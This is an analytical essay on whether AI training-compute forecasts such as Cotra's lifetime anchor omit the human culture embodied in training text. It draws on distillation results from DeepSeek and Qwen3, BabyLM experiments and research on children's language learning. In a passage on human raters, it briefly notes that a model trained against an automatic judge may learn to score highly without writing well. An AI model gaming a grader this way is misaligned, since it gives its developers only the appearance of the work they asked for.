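The computation that went into what one person inherits cannot, by definition, exceed the total for human history, which was 1e35 FLOP. People who had to rediscover that knowledge from scratch might need more, if history was lucky. Ege Erdil makes a similar argument about evolution, and would add as many as 6 orders of magnitude for the possibility that it was unusually quick on Earth (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*). Earth could be unrepresentative because only a planet where evolution produced intelligent life has anyone to make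 the estimate.

Still, much of the computation done by human brains should not be counted. People sleep for about a third of their lives. Most of their waking thought goes into things like finding the way home, which they have to do again each day. Much of the thought that did go into discovery repeated what others had already found, and some of the results were lost, so nobody inherits them now.

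We can put made-up numbers on this. If people are awake for two-thirds of the time, spend 1% of their waking thought trying to find or improve something, and nine-tenths of that is repeated or lost, then the useful part of the total is

1e35 × 0.67 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 7e31 FLOP

If the 1% should be 0.01%, the answer is 7e29. So the method supports "several OOM below the total" and not much more.

Independent invention provides some evidence. The peoples of the Americas developed farming, cities, writing and accurate calendars during well over ten thousand years of almost no contact with the rest of the world. If about a tenth of the world's people lived there between 8000 BC and 1500 AD (another assumption), Fabiano and Clare's figures imply that they lived a combined 220 billion years or so. That is 7e33 FLOP, most of which had nothing to do with inventing writing. This real case of rediscovery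 by whole civilisations therefore took less than a tenth of the total computation.

It also shows how much a society starting again might need to inherit. The first Americans brought language, fire and stone tools. Calculus and the telephone are weaker cases, since their inventors already had most of what they needed.

The new sign language in Nicaragua suggests a far bigger saving. Suppose 300 young people took ten years to create it. That is 3,000 brain-years, or about 1e26 FLOP, which is about 100 lifetimes. This total includes all the time they spent asleep or doing other things.

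Nobody knows how much computation the first human language took. By Fabiano and Clare's count, people lived a total of 279 billion life-years between 190,000 and 50,000 BC. If the first language took all the thinking people did in that period, it took about 9e33 FLOP, and the children in Managua would have done something comparable with roughly one 90-millionth of that. Reducing the computation for the whole of culture by the same factor would bring it from 1e35 FLOP to about 1e27.

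That is almost certainly too optimistic. Language is probably the best case, since evolution may have prepared children to create one. The comparison also covers only making a language, not discovering the things that words like *niacin* name, and the discovery usually takes more computation.

Another reason for caution is that acquiring knowledge takes more than thinking. Someone testing a maize recipe has to wait months for pellagra to appear, however fast their brain runs. Much of the historical total is the thinking people did while they waited for crops to grow, travellers to return or patients to recover. A society that started again could leave out this idle thinking, but it would still need the crops, journeys and patients, which can't be counted in FLOP unless somebody simulates them.

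### Raising a child in a simulation

One way to use the lifetime anchor is to imagine running a brain-like program from infancy to adulthood in a simulated world. The anchor gives 1e24 FLOP for the program, but this leaves out the computation of the people the simulated child would need to talk to.

If the simulation runs the parents only while they are attending to the child, they add about 1e23 FLOP, as before. School adds more, because the simulation also has to run the 24 classmates who share the teacher. Over 13,000 hours, the teacher takes 4.7e22 FLOP and the classmates take 1.1e24, which is more than the child uses in 32 years. Simulating a village of 100 people for those 32 years would take 1e26 FLOP, or 100 lifetimes.

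These figures are the computation needed for one child. If the developer wants to train all 25 pupils, the classmates no longer count as overhead, and the computation per learner falls back to a little over one lifetime.

Making the other people less detailed might save computation. Bostrom discusses simulations in which most of humanity consists of "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people don't notice anything suspicious. He thinks it is unclear how much less computation shadow-people would take. A shadow shopkeeper would probably need only a few phrases, but a shadow mother who has to answer a four-year-old's questions for several hours a day would need most of the abilities of a real one.

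The adults also need something to teach. A copy of the infant program can play a classmate but not the teacher, because it has learned no more than the pupil has. If the developer raised the teacher in an earlier simulation, that teacher would need a teacher too, and continuing this way would eventually mean simulating a good part of human history. In practice the developer would use real people, or give the simulated ones knowledge taken from real people's records.

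The forecaster Nuño Sempere has made a similar objection to the evolution anchor. Cotra counts the computation in animals' nervous systems. But neurons respond to what happens around them, so anyone who reran evolution would have to compute the surroundings too. A program that learns to play Go, for instance, has to keep track of the board as well as choose its moves.

The objections are similar, but they concern different omissions. The evolution anchor includes every nervous system, so it already counts the other animals that make up a large part of any animal's surroundings, but it leaves out the physical world. The lifetime anchor includes only one brain, so it leaves out both the physical world and everyone else. For a human upbringing, the other people are probably the larger omission. Bostrom argues that most of the computation for a convincing simulated world would go to the brains,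 because the rest needs only enough detail to stop the inhabitants noticing anything wrong. The simulation could leave out the inside of the Earth, for example, until someone dug there.

How much Sempere's objection matters depends on how detailed the simulated environment has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the available estimates. Sempere's figures for the environment range from 5e27 to at least 4e29 FLOP, which would leave the anchor at 1e41. Another critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 1e60 FLOP. Erdil arrived at 1e45 FLOP by calculating how much computation the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency.

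Ahuja and Schmidt think nature falls well short of that limit. They estimated 6e40 FLOP by assuming that all this energy produced computation only as efficiently as a human brain does, and 2e40 FLOP by assuming the efficiency of the whole human body. Both estimates are slightly below Cotra's original figure, even though they are meant as upper bounds.

They first tried to improve on Sempere's estimate but gave up because weather and soil did not come about through arithmetic operations, so there is no obvious way to convert them into FLOP. They could have looked for the simplest world in which intelligence would still evolve, but that would have replaced the computation evolution took with a guess about how much it might have taken. Estimating the computation needed to rediscover culture has the same weakness. That figure would matter most to a developer who had to start without human records,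 but it is also the hardest to estimate from history.

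## Do AI systems inherit the same culture through their training data?

The main reply to the objection is that a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) inherits calculus from textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts, much as a child inherits it from a teacher. If that's right, Cotra's comparison omits the roughly 1e35 FLOP of past human thought from both sides, and the omission doesn't make her forecast too early.

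Developers start by collecting a large amount of text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an English word is about 1.3 tokens). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token more likely. A model that has learned some of the method used in a worked solution will predict the solution's last line better than one that hasn't.

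For the reply to succeed, the text has to contain what people inherit, and the model has to be able to extract it.

### Libraries and readers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

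Unlike a library catalogue, models can reorganise what people wrote, for example by turning an ornate passage into plain language. Farrell and colleagues compare this with a market price, which compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. The compression loses detail, and models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training text. They probably inherit arithmetic much more reliably than the Cuna's knowledge of the forest in Darien.

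People can also perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues judged in 2025 that AI systems were very far from being able to do this, and that making language models bigger would not change that. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their work, calls it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

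Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains the limit with the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with that person, while intellect is what intelligent people have stored in shared forms. The alphabet is one example, and millions of people have learned it who could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks language models offer stored intellect and not intelligence.

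This strongly supports one half of the reply. If a model is a kind of library, it contains results without repeating the work that produced them. But a library doesn't use its books, and the lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed to produce a reader who can. A developer who gets the books from training data might still need that computation.

The claims about what models cannot do are less secure. Shalizi denies that they reason or plan at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems and received rewards for correct answers. It got 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. DeepSeek-V3, which the company built from the same base with more conventional training, got 39.2%. One can still describe R1-Zero as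 sampling from a probability distribution over text, but the rewards have shifted that distribution away from what people wrote and towards correct answers.

A cultural technology could also be transformative in Cotra's sense, since her definition depends on economic effects, not on whether the system is an agent. Farrell and colleagues think print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the social upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries.

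### A second of thought per token

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much human computation goes into a training set. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.5e13. Suppose a person took one second to write each token, which is about the speed of somebody typing 45 words a minute without pausing. At Cotra's rate for the brain, the writing took

1.5e13 tokens × 1 s × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1.5e28 FLOP

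This is arithmetic on an assumed writing speed, not a measurement. It comes to about 15,000 of the lifetimes that the anchor counts.

A common rule of thumb for the training run is six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 22 billion parameters per token and trained on 36 trillion tokens.

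| Model | Writing the text, at 1 s per token | Training on it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base | 1.5e28 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP | 4,500 |
| Qwen3, largest | 3.6e28 FLOP | 4.8e24 FLOP | 7,600 |

The number of tokens cancels out of the ratio, so the last column only compares one second of a brain with the computation a model uses to learn from one token. The two would be equal for a model that used about 170 trillion parameters at a time. (A brain has about that many synapses. This is no coincidence, since Cotra's rate is based on them.)

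Companies often don't publish the figures needed for this calculation for their largest models. If one of these models were trained on the same text as DeepSeek with a hundred times as much computation, the training run would take 3.3e26 FLOP. Writing the text would still have taken about 45 times that amount.

The assumed one second per token is too low for careful writing. An author who spends 2,000 hours on a textbook of 200,000 tokens takes 36 seconds per token, and a scientist who spends a working year on a paper of 10,000 tokens takes 12 minutes per token. If every token in the training set had taken 12 minutes, the total would be about 1e31 FLOP, ten times the earlier estimate for all the research ever done, so very little of the text can have taken that long.

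The assumption of a second of human thought per token is too high for other text, because people copy and paste, and programs generate web pages. Alibaba's researchers had earlier models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, instructions and code for Qwen3. DeepSeek's researchers didn't deliberately add such text, but noticed that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

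A larger problem is that the time spent writing a text doesn't measure how much work it saves a reader. A long record of coin tosses would save nobody any work, while a single page on treating maize with wood ash could prevent a lot of illness. The calculation also leaves out the thinking people did before writing. The 1.5e28 FLOP for writing is only about one seven-millionth of the total for all human thought.

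On the AI side, the figures for training leave out failed runs, small experiments and data preparation. Alibaba's researchers, for example, used an automated system to label more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety.

Despite these gaps, the comparison still makes it likely that training takes so little computation partly because the text already exists. A developer who had to simulate the writers, even only while they typed, would need thousands of times more computation for that than for training the model.

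### The teacher's bill

The same accounting problem comes up between AI models, where we have much better numbers. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training the student can take little computation because somebody else has already done the computation to train the teacher.

DeepSeek's researchers used R1 to help produce 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, they also trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of the examples.

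| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The distilled model did better on every test, and its lead was largest on the mathematics contest. This is good evidence that learning from a teacher's answers can help a model more than a lot of practice. It doesn't show how much computation either method used.

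Alibaba's researchers did measure the price. They started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on answers from larger Qwen3 models. Then they compared two ways of improving it on mathematics and programming:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

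(A GPU is the kind of chip that developers use for training.) Distillation gave a better result for a tenth of the computing time.

In this kind of distillation, the student writes its own solution, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. The training program then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With reinforcement learning, the student may write thousands of tokens, but the reward indicates only whether the final answer was right. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward provides a roughly fixed number of bits of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, while the amount from a teacher grows with the attempt's length. The networks that had to learn the three-shape puzzle from a single yes or no were in a similar position to the student trained with reinforcement learning.

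Alibaba's researchers also think distillation lets a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. When they gave the model 64 attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning didn't increase the share it solved at least once, but distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 contest and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one. Each contest has 30 questions, so each gain is one extra question. The evidence that distillation takes less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it lets a student solve new problems.

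The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include any of the teacher's training. We can estimate what is missing with the same rule of thumb as before, if we also assume that each GPU performs 4e14 useful FLOP per second:

| Item | FLOP, roughly |
|---|---|
| Training a teacher on text | 5e24 to 7e24 |
| Training the student on text | 1.7e24 |
| Reinforcement learning for the student | 2.6e22 |
| Distillation for the student | 2.6e21 |

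Training the teacher on text took about 2,000 times as much computation as the distillation run. The student also needed its own training on 36 trillion tokens before it could benefit from the teacher, just as a pupil has to know a good deal before a calculus lesson helps.

This gives AI versions of the three measures of the computation behind inherited work. The teacher took at least 5e24 FLOP in total. Alibaba used the method for six small models, so each one's share is about 1e24 FLOP, and a seventh would add only the computation for its own lessons. (The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) later applied the same method to small models that process images as well as text.) The reinforcement learning run gives some idea of how much computation rediscovery would take. It achieved about two-thirds of the lessons' gain on the 2024 contest with ten times their computation, or about half a percent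 of the teacher's total. Full rediscovery would take more, because this student had already been trained on its teachers' answers.

Results from 2026 also leave the teachers' training out of their computation figures. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each run uses two GPUs. The new method uses three already trained models instead of a single teacher, but a training step takes only 20% longer (1,043 seconds against 868), because generating the student's own text takes most of the time. The timings include running the three models but not training them. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a form of self-distillation that uses 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. That figure is second-hand, and it partly reflects shorter texts and smaller batches.

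Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher model is misleading for a company that wants to build the first model of its kind, but not for one that already has a teacher. DeepSeek's researchers warn that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What people don't write down

Like the finished flakes in the flint experiment, a published text often contains the result, but the reader may have to work out how somebody made it. When mathematicians publish a proof, they usually leave out the failed ideas they spent days on.

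DeepSeek's researchers found a practical problem with the worked answers that people write for models to imitate, which often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them. R1-Zero studied no such answers after its general training on text. It learned to check its own work and try other approaches because doing so led to more rewards. The researchers then trained other models on reasoning written out by R1-Zero and its successor. Written-out reasoning can therefore fill part of the gap, but here a model had to produce it first, which took computation that the human records had not made unnecessary.

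R1-Zero still depended heavily on what people had written. Its general training included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's researchers think this is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to reward. They had earlier tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, which wrote longer and longer answers, repeated themselves and didn't improve.

Copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models from the web can't fully explain R1-Zero's results. To test this possibility, the researchers gave the same kind of training to a mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models of that sort came out. It got 22.3% on the 2024 contest, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, though this was still far below R1-Zero's score.

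Training text passes on some tacit skills but not others. Shalizi points out that people deep in a tradition follow many conventions they have never put into words. Newcomers learn these by reading a lot and trying to write the same kind of work, preferably with supervision. Language models have learned nearly all such conventions for written work because the patterns appear in the text. But text about flint doesn't show how hard to strike it.

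Bodily practice may matter for thinking as well as for manual work. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on the theory that people build abstract concepts out of physical experience. If so, a model has learned the word *balance* without the experience that gives it meaning for people. But this is an argument about what concepts are, so we can't infer from it which tasks a model will fail at. More text probably wouldn't provide the missing experience, but video or a robot's own practice might.

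A teacher can also see where a particular pupil has gone wrong and correct them, which a book can't do. Alibaba's results suggest that this correction helps. The student scored 55.0% after studying only answers written by its teachers, and 74.4% after the teachers had also responded to its own attempts. Some of this gain may come from the extra training alone, but the student with ten times as much practice and only right-or-wrong feedback improved less.

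People supply some of the correction too. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of workers rate model outputs. Human help is especially useful where no program can check the answer. In writing, for example, a model trained against an automatic judge may learn to score highly without writing well. For tasks like this, DeepSeek's researchers used examples that people had prepared and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

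More training data may fill some of the gaps. Qwen3 trained on twice as many tokens as the previous version, and its base models roughly match older ones about twice their size. However, its developers also changed the models' design and chose the text more carefully, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra data alone. Some of the new text came from PDF files that an AI model converted into plain text, which let Qwen3 inherit human knowledge that had been out of reach. Text written by other models is less helpful here, because it can explain an old result more clearly but can't add observations that nobody recorded.

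The records are also uneven. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, up from 29, but much of what people know exists only in speech and practice. Models can therefore inherit little of what is known in communities that rarely write it down.

### Squirrels and seal hunters

All of this assumes that children learn from other people in roughly the way models learn from text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison, and argued about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*.

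Sutton thinks children learn by trying things and seeing what happens. A baby waves its arms and moves its eyes, and nobody supplies examples of the correct movements. He says animals learn to predict and control events by trial and error, and that imitation is not a basic learning process. Squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He calls language "a small veneer on the surface" and thinks somebody who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

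Sutton's objection to language models follows from this. He argues that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that because they have no goal in the world, nothing in it can show them that they were wrong. He also expects methods that learn from experience to eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge, because experience can supply far more data than people can.

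Patel replied that squirrels can't go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that we need to explain what sets people apart. He used Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely take many steps, and no one could reason them all out alone. A young hunter has to start by copying older ones. Sutton accepted this account, but still called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

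If *basic* means what comes first in life, Sutton has a good case, and Heyes, who thinks babies learn to imitate through experience, could agree with much of it. But the evidence favours Patel if *basic* means what accounts for most of an adult's abilities. Toddlers were far better than apes at copying a demonstrated solution, and extra schooling in Norway raised test scores without any extra brain computation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also suggests that Sutton had infants in mind while Patel was thinking of science and engineering. Patel's sense is more relevant here because the lifetime anchor is about what a competent adult can do.

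About a week later, Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are not really opposites. A model that predicts the next token makes a guess and gets a reward according to how good it was, so he describes imitation as reinforcement learning over a very short period. This stretches the term, because a model's bad guess has no effect on the training text that comes next, whereas a child who says a word wrongly may get the wrong toy. Patel admits that neither method describes human learning well, and suggests that machine imitation may resemble cultural learning about as much as planes resemble birds.

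Patel's stronger argument is that imitation gives a model a starting point for learning by trial and error. Developers have used reinforcement learning to get models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he thinks this would not have worked on a model that had learned nothing from people, because it would never have produced a correct answer to reward. R1-Zero's dependence on its earlier training is consistent with this. Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

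The Go-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero provide evidence for both sides. AlphaGo first trained on human games and became better than any person, so starting from human knowledge did it no obvious harm. AlphaZero became better still without any human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Medicine and farming don't allow this kind of practice, because a single trial can take months.

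Patel agrees with Sutton that today's models learn too little from experience and depend on a limited supply of human data. If language models reach general intelligence first, he expects the systems they build next to follow Sutton's design. Even those systems would inherit something from human culture, because the language models would have learned how to design them from human text.

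## Does good teaching explain why children learn from so little data?

Developers train language models on trillions of words, but children need far fewer. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies indicating that children handle grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

One explanation is that adults make language easier for children to work out. Parents tend to speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences with a limited vocabulary, and they often name whatever the child is looking at. A child who hears "dog" while a dog is barking has fewer possible meanings to consider. If this is right, children are less efficient learners than they seem, and a model given the same input should need much less text.

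This matters for the lifetime anchor because Cotra's first reason for multiplying a lifetime's computation by 1,000 is that models need far more experience than people do.

### Counting the words

In 2020 Cotra compared the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 with human reading. At a person's reading speed they would take about 100 billion seconds, or 100 of the lifetimes that the anchor counts. (This reader never sleeps or puts the book down.)

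Most of what children learn from is speech. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how many words people around a child produce, from about 100,000 a month where there is little talk to a million where there is a lot:

| | By age 5 | By age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Little speech | 6 million | 30 million |
| A lot of speech | 60 million | 200 million |
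| A lot of speech, plus two or three books a week | – | 400 million |

Frank put the gap between people and the models of the time at three to five orders of magnitude. The gap has since grown. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 28 trillion words. That is 70,000 times the keen reader's total and nearly a million times the lowest estimate.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because no child learns 119 languages and a lot of computer code. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters and check what it learns. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept both limits for the 2026 round and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

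BabyLM's main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues review scored 86% after training on 100 million words. People score close to 90%, so the gap between models and people has nearly closed for common points of grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, reports that Llama 2 scored 84% after training on 2 trillion tokens.

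Some of these scores depended on training on the same text many times. The winner of the first round made more than 450 passes through its 100 million words. The organisers have since limited training to ten passes, because a child doesn't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

The gap is wider for other skills. Bazin and colleagues report that small models did hardly better than guessing on the grammar of questions, whether they trained on 10 million words or 50 million. In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, entries scored below 60% on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%. Large models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues cite evidence that models develop the mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 30 to 60 times as many words as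 a child in even a talkative family hears by age five.

### Parents' speech as training data

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested the hypothesis in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* by training the same models on different kinds of text. They used five training sets of about 29 million words each. One came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. The others were Wikipedia articles, film and television subtitles, a sample of BabyLM's mixed text, and fictional conversations with children, written by GPT-4.

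The researchers used two small models, GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They tested the models' grammar with pairs of sentences made from words that small children know. They also measured how closely each model's word similarities matched people's judgements, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word similarity |
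|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4's conversations | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |

The real conversations with children came last in three of the four columns and roughly tied with Wikipedia for last in the other, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the transcripts have faults as training text, such as garbled words. About 90% of them involve children aged two to five, and the average utterance is about four words long, so the models saw few complicated sentences.

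Other studies have had mixed results. In a 2021 study, models trained on speech to English-speaking children did better than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*. They compared the two kinds of text in English, French and German, using three grammar tests, and found no consistent advantage for speech to children. Bazin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their review, although in one of the studies they cover, training on a mixture that included speech to children worked better than training on Wikipedia.

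Simple speech could still help children in ways that don't apply to a model. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a paper on how parents repeat and rephrase what they say, cites evidence that four-month-olds prefer this kind of speech and that infants find it easier to divide into words. Nothing has to hold a model's attention, because the training program feeds it every word, and written text already has spaces between words. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the words parents choose don't contain a shortcut to grammar, but weaker evidence that their way of speaking doesn't help a baby.

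### Easy sentences first

Adults also use longer sentences as a child grows. A good order of examples can provably make parity functions much easier to learn, so order might matter for language too.

Feng and colleagues sorted the conversations by the child's age, divided them into five blocks, and trained GPT-2 on each block ten times before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6% on grammar when training started with the youngest children, 77.6% when it started with the oldest, and 76.9% when the order was random. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

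BabyLM entrants have tried many other orders. In the first round, 13 of the 31 teams used a curriculum, sorting text by features such as sentence length, word frequency or grammatical complexity. Most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically compared the common types of curriculum, found that none helped consistently, and won a prize for its negative result. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but the winning entries changed the model or the training method instead.

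Bazin and colleagues (September 2026) distinguish training orders that people design from those that depend on the model's progress. The first kind does not reliably help, but the second can make a substantial difference. One of the 2025 winners concentrated on the words that the model predicted worst at each stage. A good tutor does something similar, but the training program did it without using anyone else's knowledge of the language.

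Parity is probably a poor guide to learning language. Unlike a half-right parity rule, a half-right grammar predicts many words correctly, so a model can improve gradually even when the sentences arrive in any order.

### Textbooks by a larger model

Small models do seem to learn better from some kinds of text than from ordinary text. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 20 percentage points higher on grammar after training on conversations invented by GPT-4 than after training on real ones. Part of the gain may come from the format, because the researchers gave the model each invented conversation as a separate example but cut the real ones into pieces of fixed length. The invented conversations also have no transcription errors.

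Frank mentions a similar collection, TinyStories, children's stories that a language model wrote using a restricted vocabulary. Small models trained on it are surprisingly competent. The 2024 BabyLM winner took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a language model wrote, and another third from web pages chosen for their educational value. Alibaba used the same idea on a far larger scale for Qwen3.

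In each case, a larger model wrote the text, and that model had trained on far more words than any child hears. GPT-4's conversations may let a student model learn from 29 million words, but only because GPT-4 had already learned from a vast amount of text. As with distillation, this is a saving only for someone who already has the larger model.

A mother who teaches her child to talk learned the language herself from perhaps 50 million words, and so did her own mother. No one in the family has read trillions of words and condensed them for the others. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because a teacher's skill can explain a child's efficiency only if the teacher's own efficiency also has an explanation.

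### Teachers that reply

Transcripts are also a poor substitute for teaching because the adult in them is responding to a child, not to the model. When a child says "goed", a parent can answer "Yes, she went", but a model trained on that conversation gets a correction for a mistake it may never have made.

In 2025 BabyLM added a category in which a larger model could respond to the student. The student could receive up to 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and write up to 100 million of its own. The organisers' example used GPT-2 as the student and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. Training went like this:

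1. The student read the beginning of a passage and wrote a continuation.
2. The teacher revised the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trained on the corrected passage.
4. The student then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

They repeated this for 20 rounds, with new text each time. In the category's winning method, the student instead continued a story, and the teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. These scores were the rewards for reinforcement learning.

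The scores below come from Charpentier and colleagues. "Human-likeness" combines tests such as whether people read slowly the same words that a model rates as improbable.

| Training | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, corrections from a teacher | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Winner, marks from a teacher | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Best text-only model overall | 62.7 | 24.2 |

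Corrections made GPT-2 slightly more human-like but slightly worse at the language tasks. A stronger model with no teacher did much better on both. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) also reports disappointing results from training on dialogue and from reinforcement learning based on child development.

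This is weak evidence against responsive teaching in general. The rules did not let the student see the probabilities the teacher gave each word, the kind of feedback that worked so well for Alibaba. The students may also have been too limited to benefit. A prize-winning 2025 paper did find that extra training with a teacher's demonstrations made a small model's replies more grammatical and cohesive.

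### Looking, pointing and asking

Children also see, touch and hear things that the words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings cover roughly 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

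The experiment shows that a fairly general learning method can connect some words to objects using one child's ordinary experience. It doesn't show that good teaching made this possible, because it didn't compare this child with one whose parents talked less or named fewer things. The model also learned only to match words to objects, not to form sentences.

BabyLM has had little success with images. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models in the category that combined text and images, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than the organisers' models. This may be because researchers don't yet know how to use images well at this scale. Children born blind learn to talk, so sight can't be essential for learning a language, but they can still touch things and act on them.

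A model learning from a recording also has no chance to act. Technology Networks, reporting on research into how toddlers learn language, describes how children create opportunities to learn by pointing, crawling and making sounds. A child who points at a kettle hears the word *kettle* when it is most useful. The child may therefore be responsible for part of what looks like an adult's good timing.

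Evolved priors could instead partly explain why children need so little data. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are consistent with many different grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. If small models had learned grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would have shown such constraints are unnecessary. Bazin and colleagues think the models have not learned it, because they do worst on the rare constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. They add that this failure does not prove him right, since a better model might still succeed.

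A simpler possibility is that children do far more computation on each word than language models do. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 120 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times performs about 9e17 FLOP. A brain at Cotra's rate does that in about 16 minutes. By age five it has performed about 1.6e23 FLOP, though most of that went into seeing, moving and other things besides language.

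In the 2025 competition, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores among the text-only entries. But all of those entries were tiny compared with a brain. If children need so little data because they use more computation, they are efficient with data but not with computation, and the lifetime anchor already counts the extra computation.

### Where adults seldom talk to babies

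Communities differ a lot in how much adults speak to small children. Bazin and colleagues cite a study which found that Tsimane' children in Bolivia, the people whose counting Pitt and colleagues tested, hear very little speech addressed to them. They still learn to talk, so children can learn a first language without adults carefully choosing and simplifying words for them.

These children can still learn from conversations around them, and perhaps from other children. But studies of children learning English have found that speech addressed to the child matters a good deal, while overheard speech has a limited effect. Children may get better at learning from overheard speech where they have to rely on it, but the studies don't settle this.

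Teaching seems to affect how quickly children learn. A study of 50 parents and their children found that the children's vocabulary later grew faster when parents used more sophisticated words and told more stories. On its own, this finding could reflect other differences between families, such as genes or income, but Feng and colleagues also cite evidence that programmes to improve how caregivers talk lead to better language learning.

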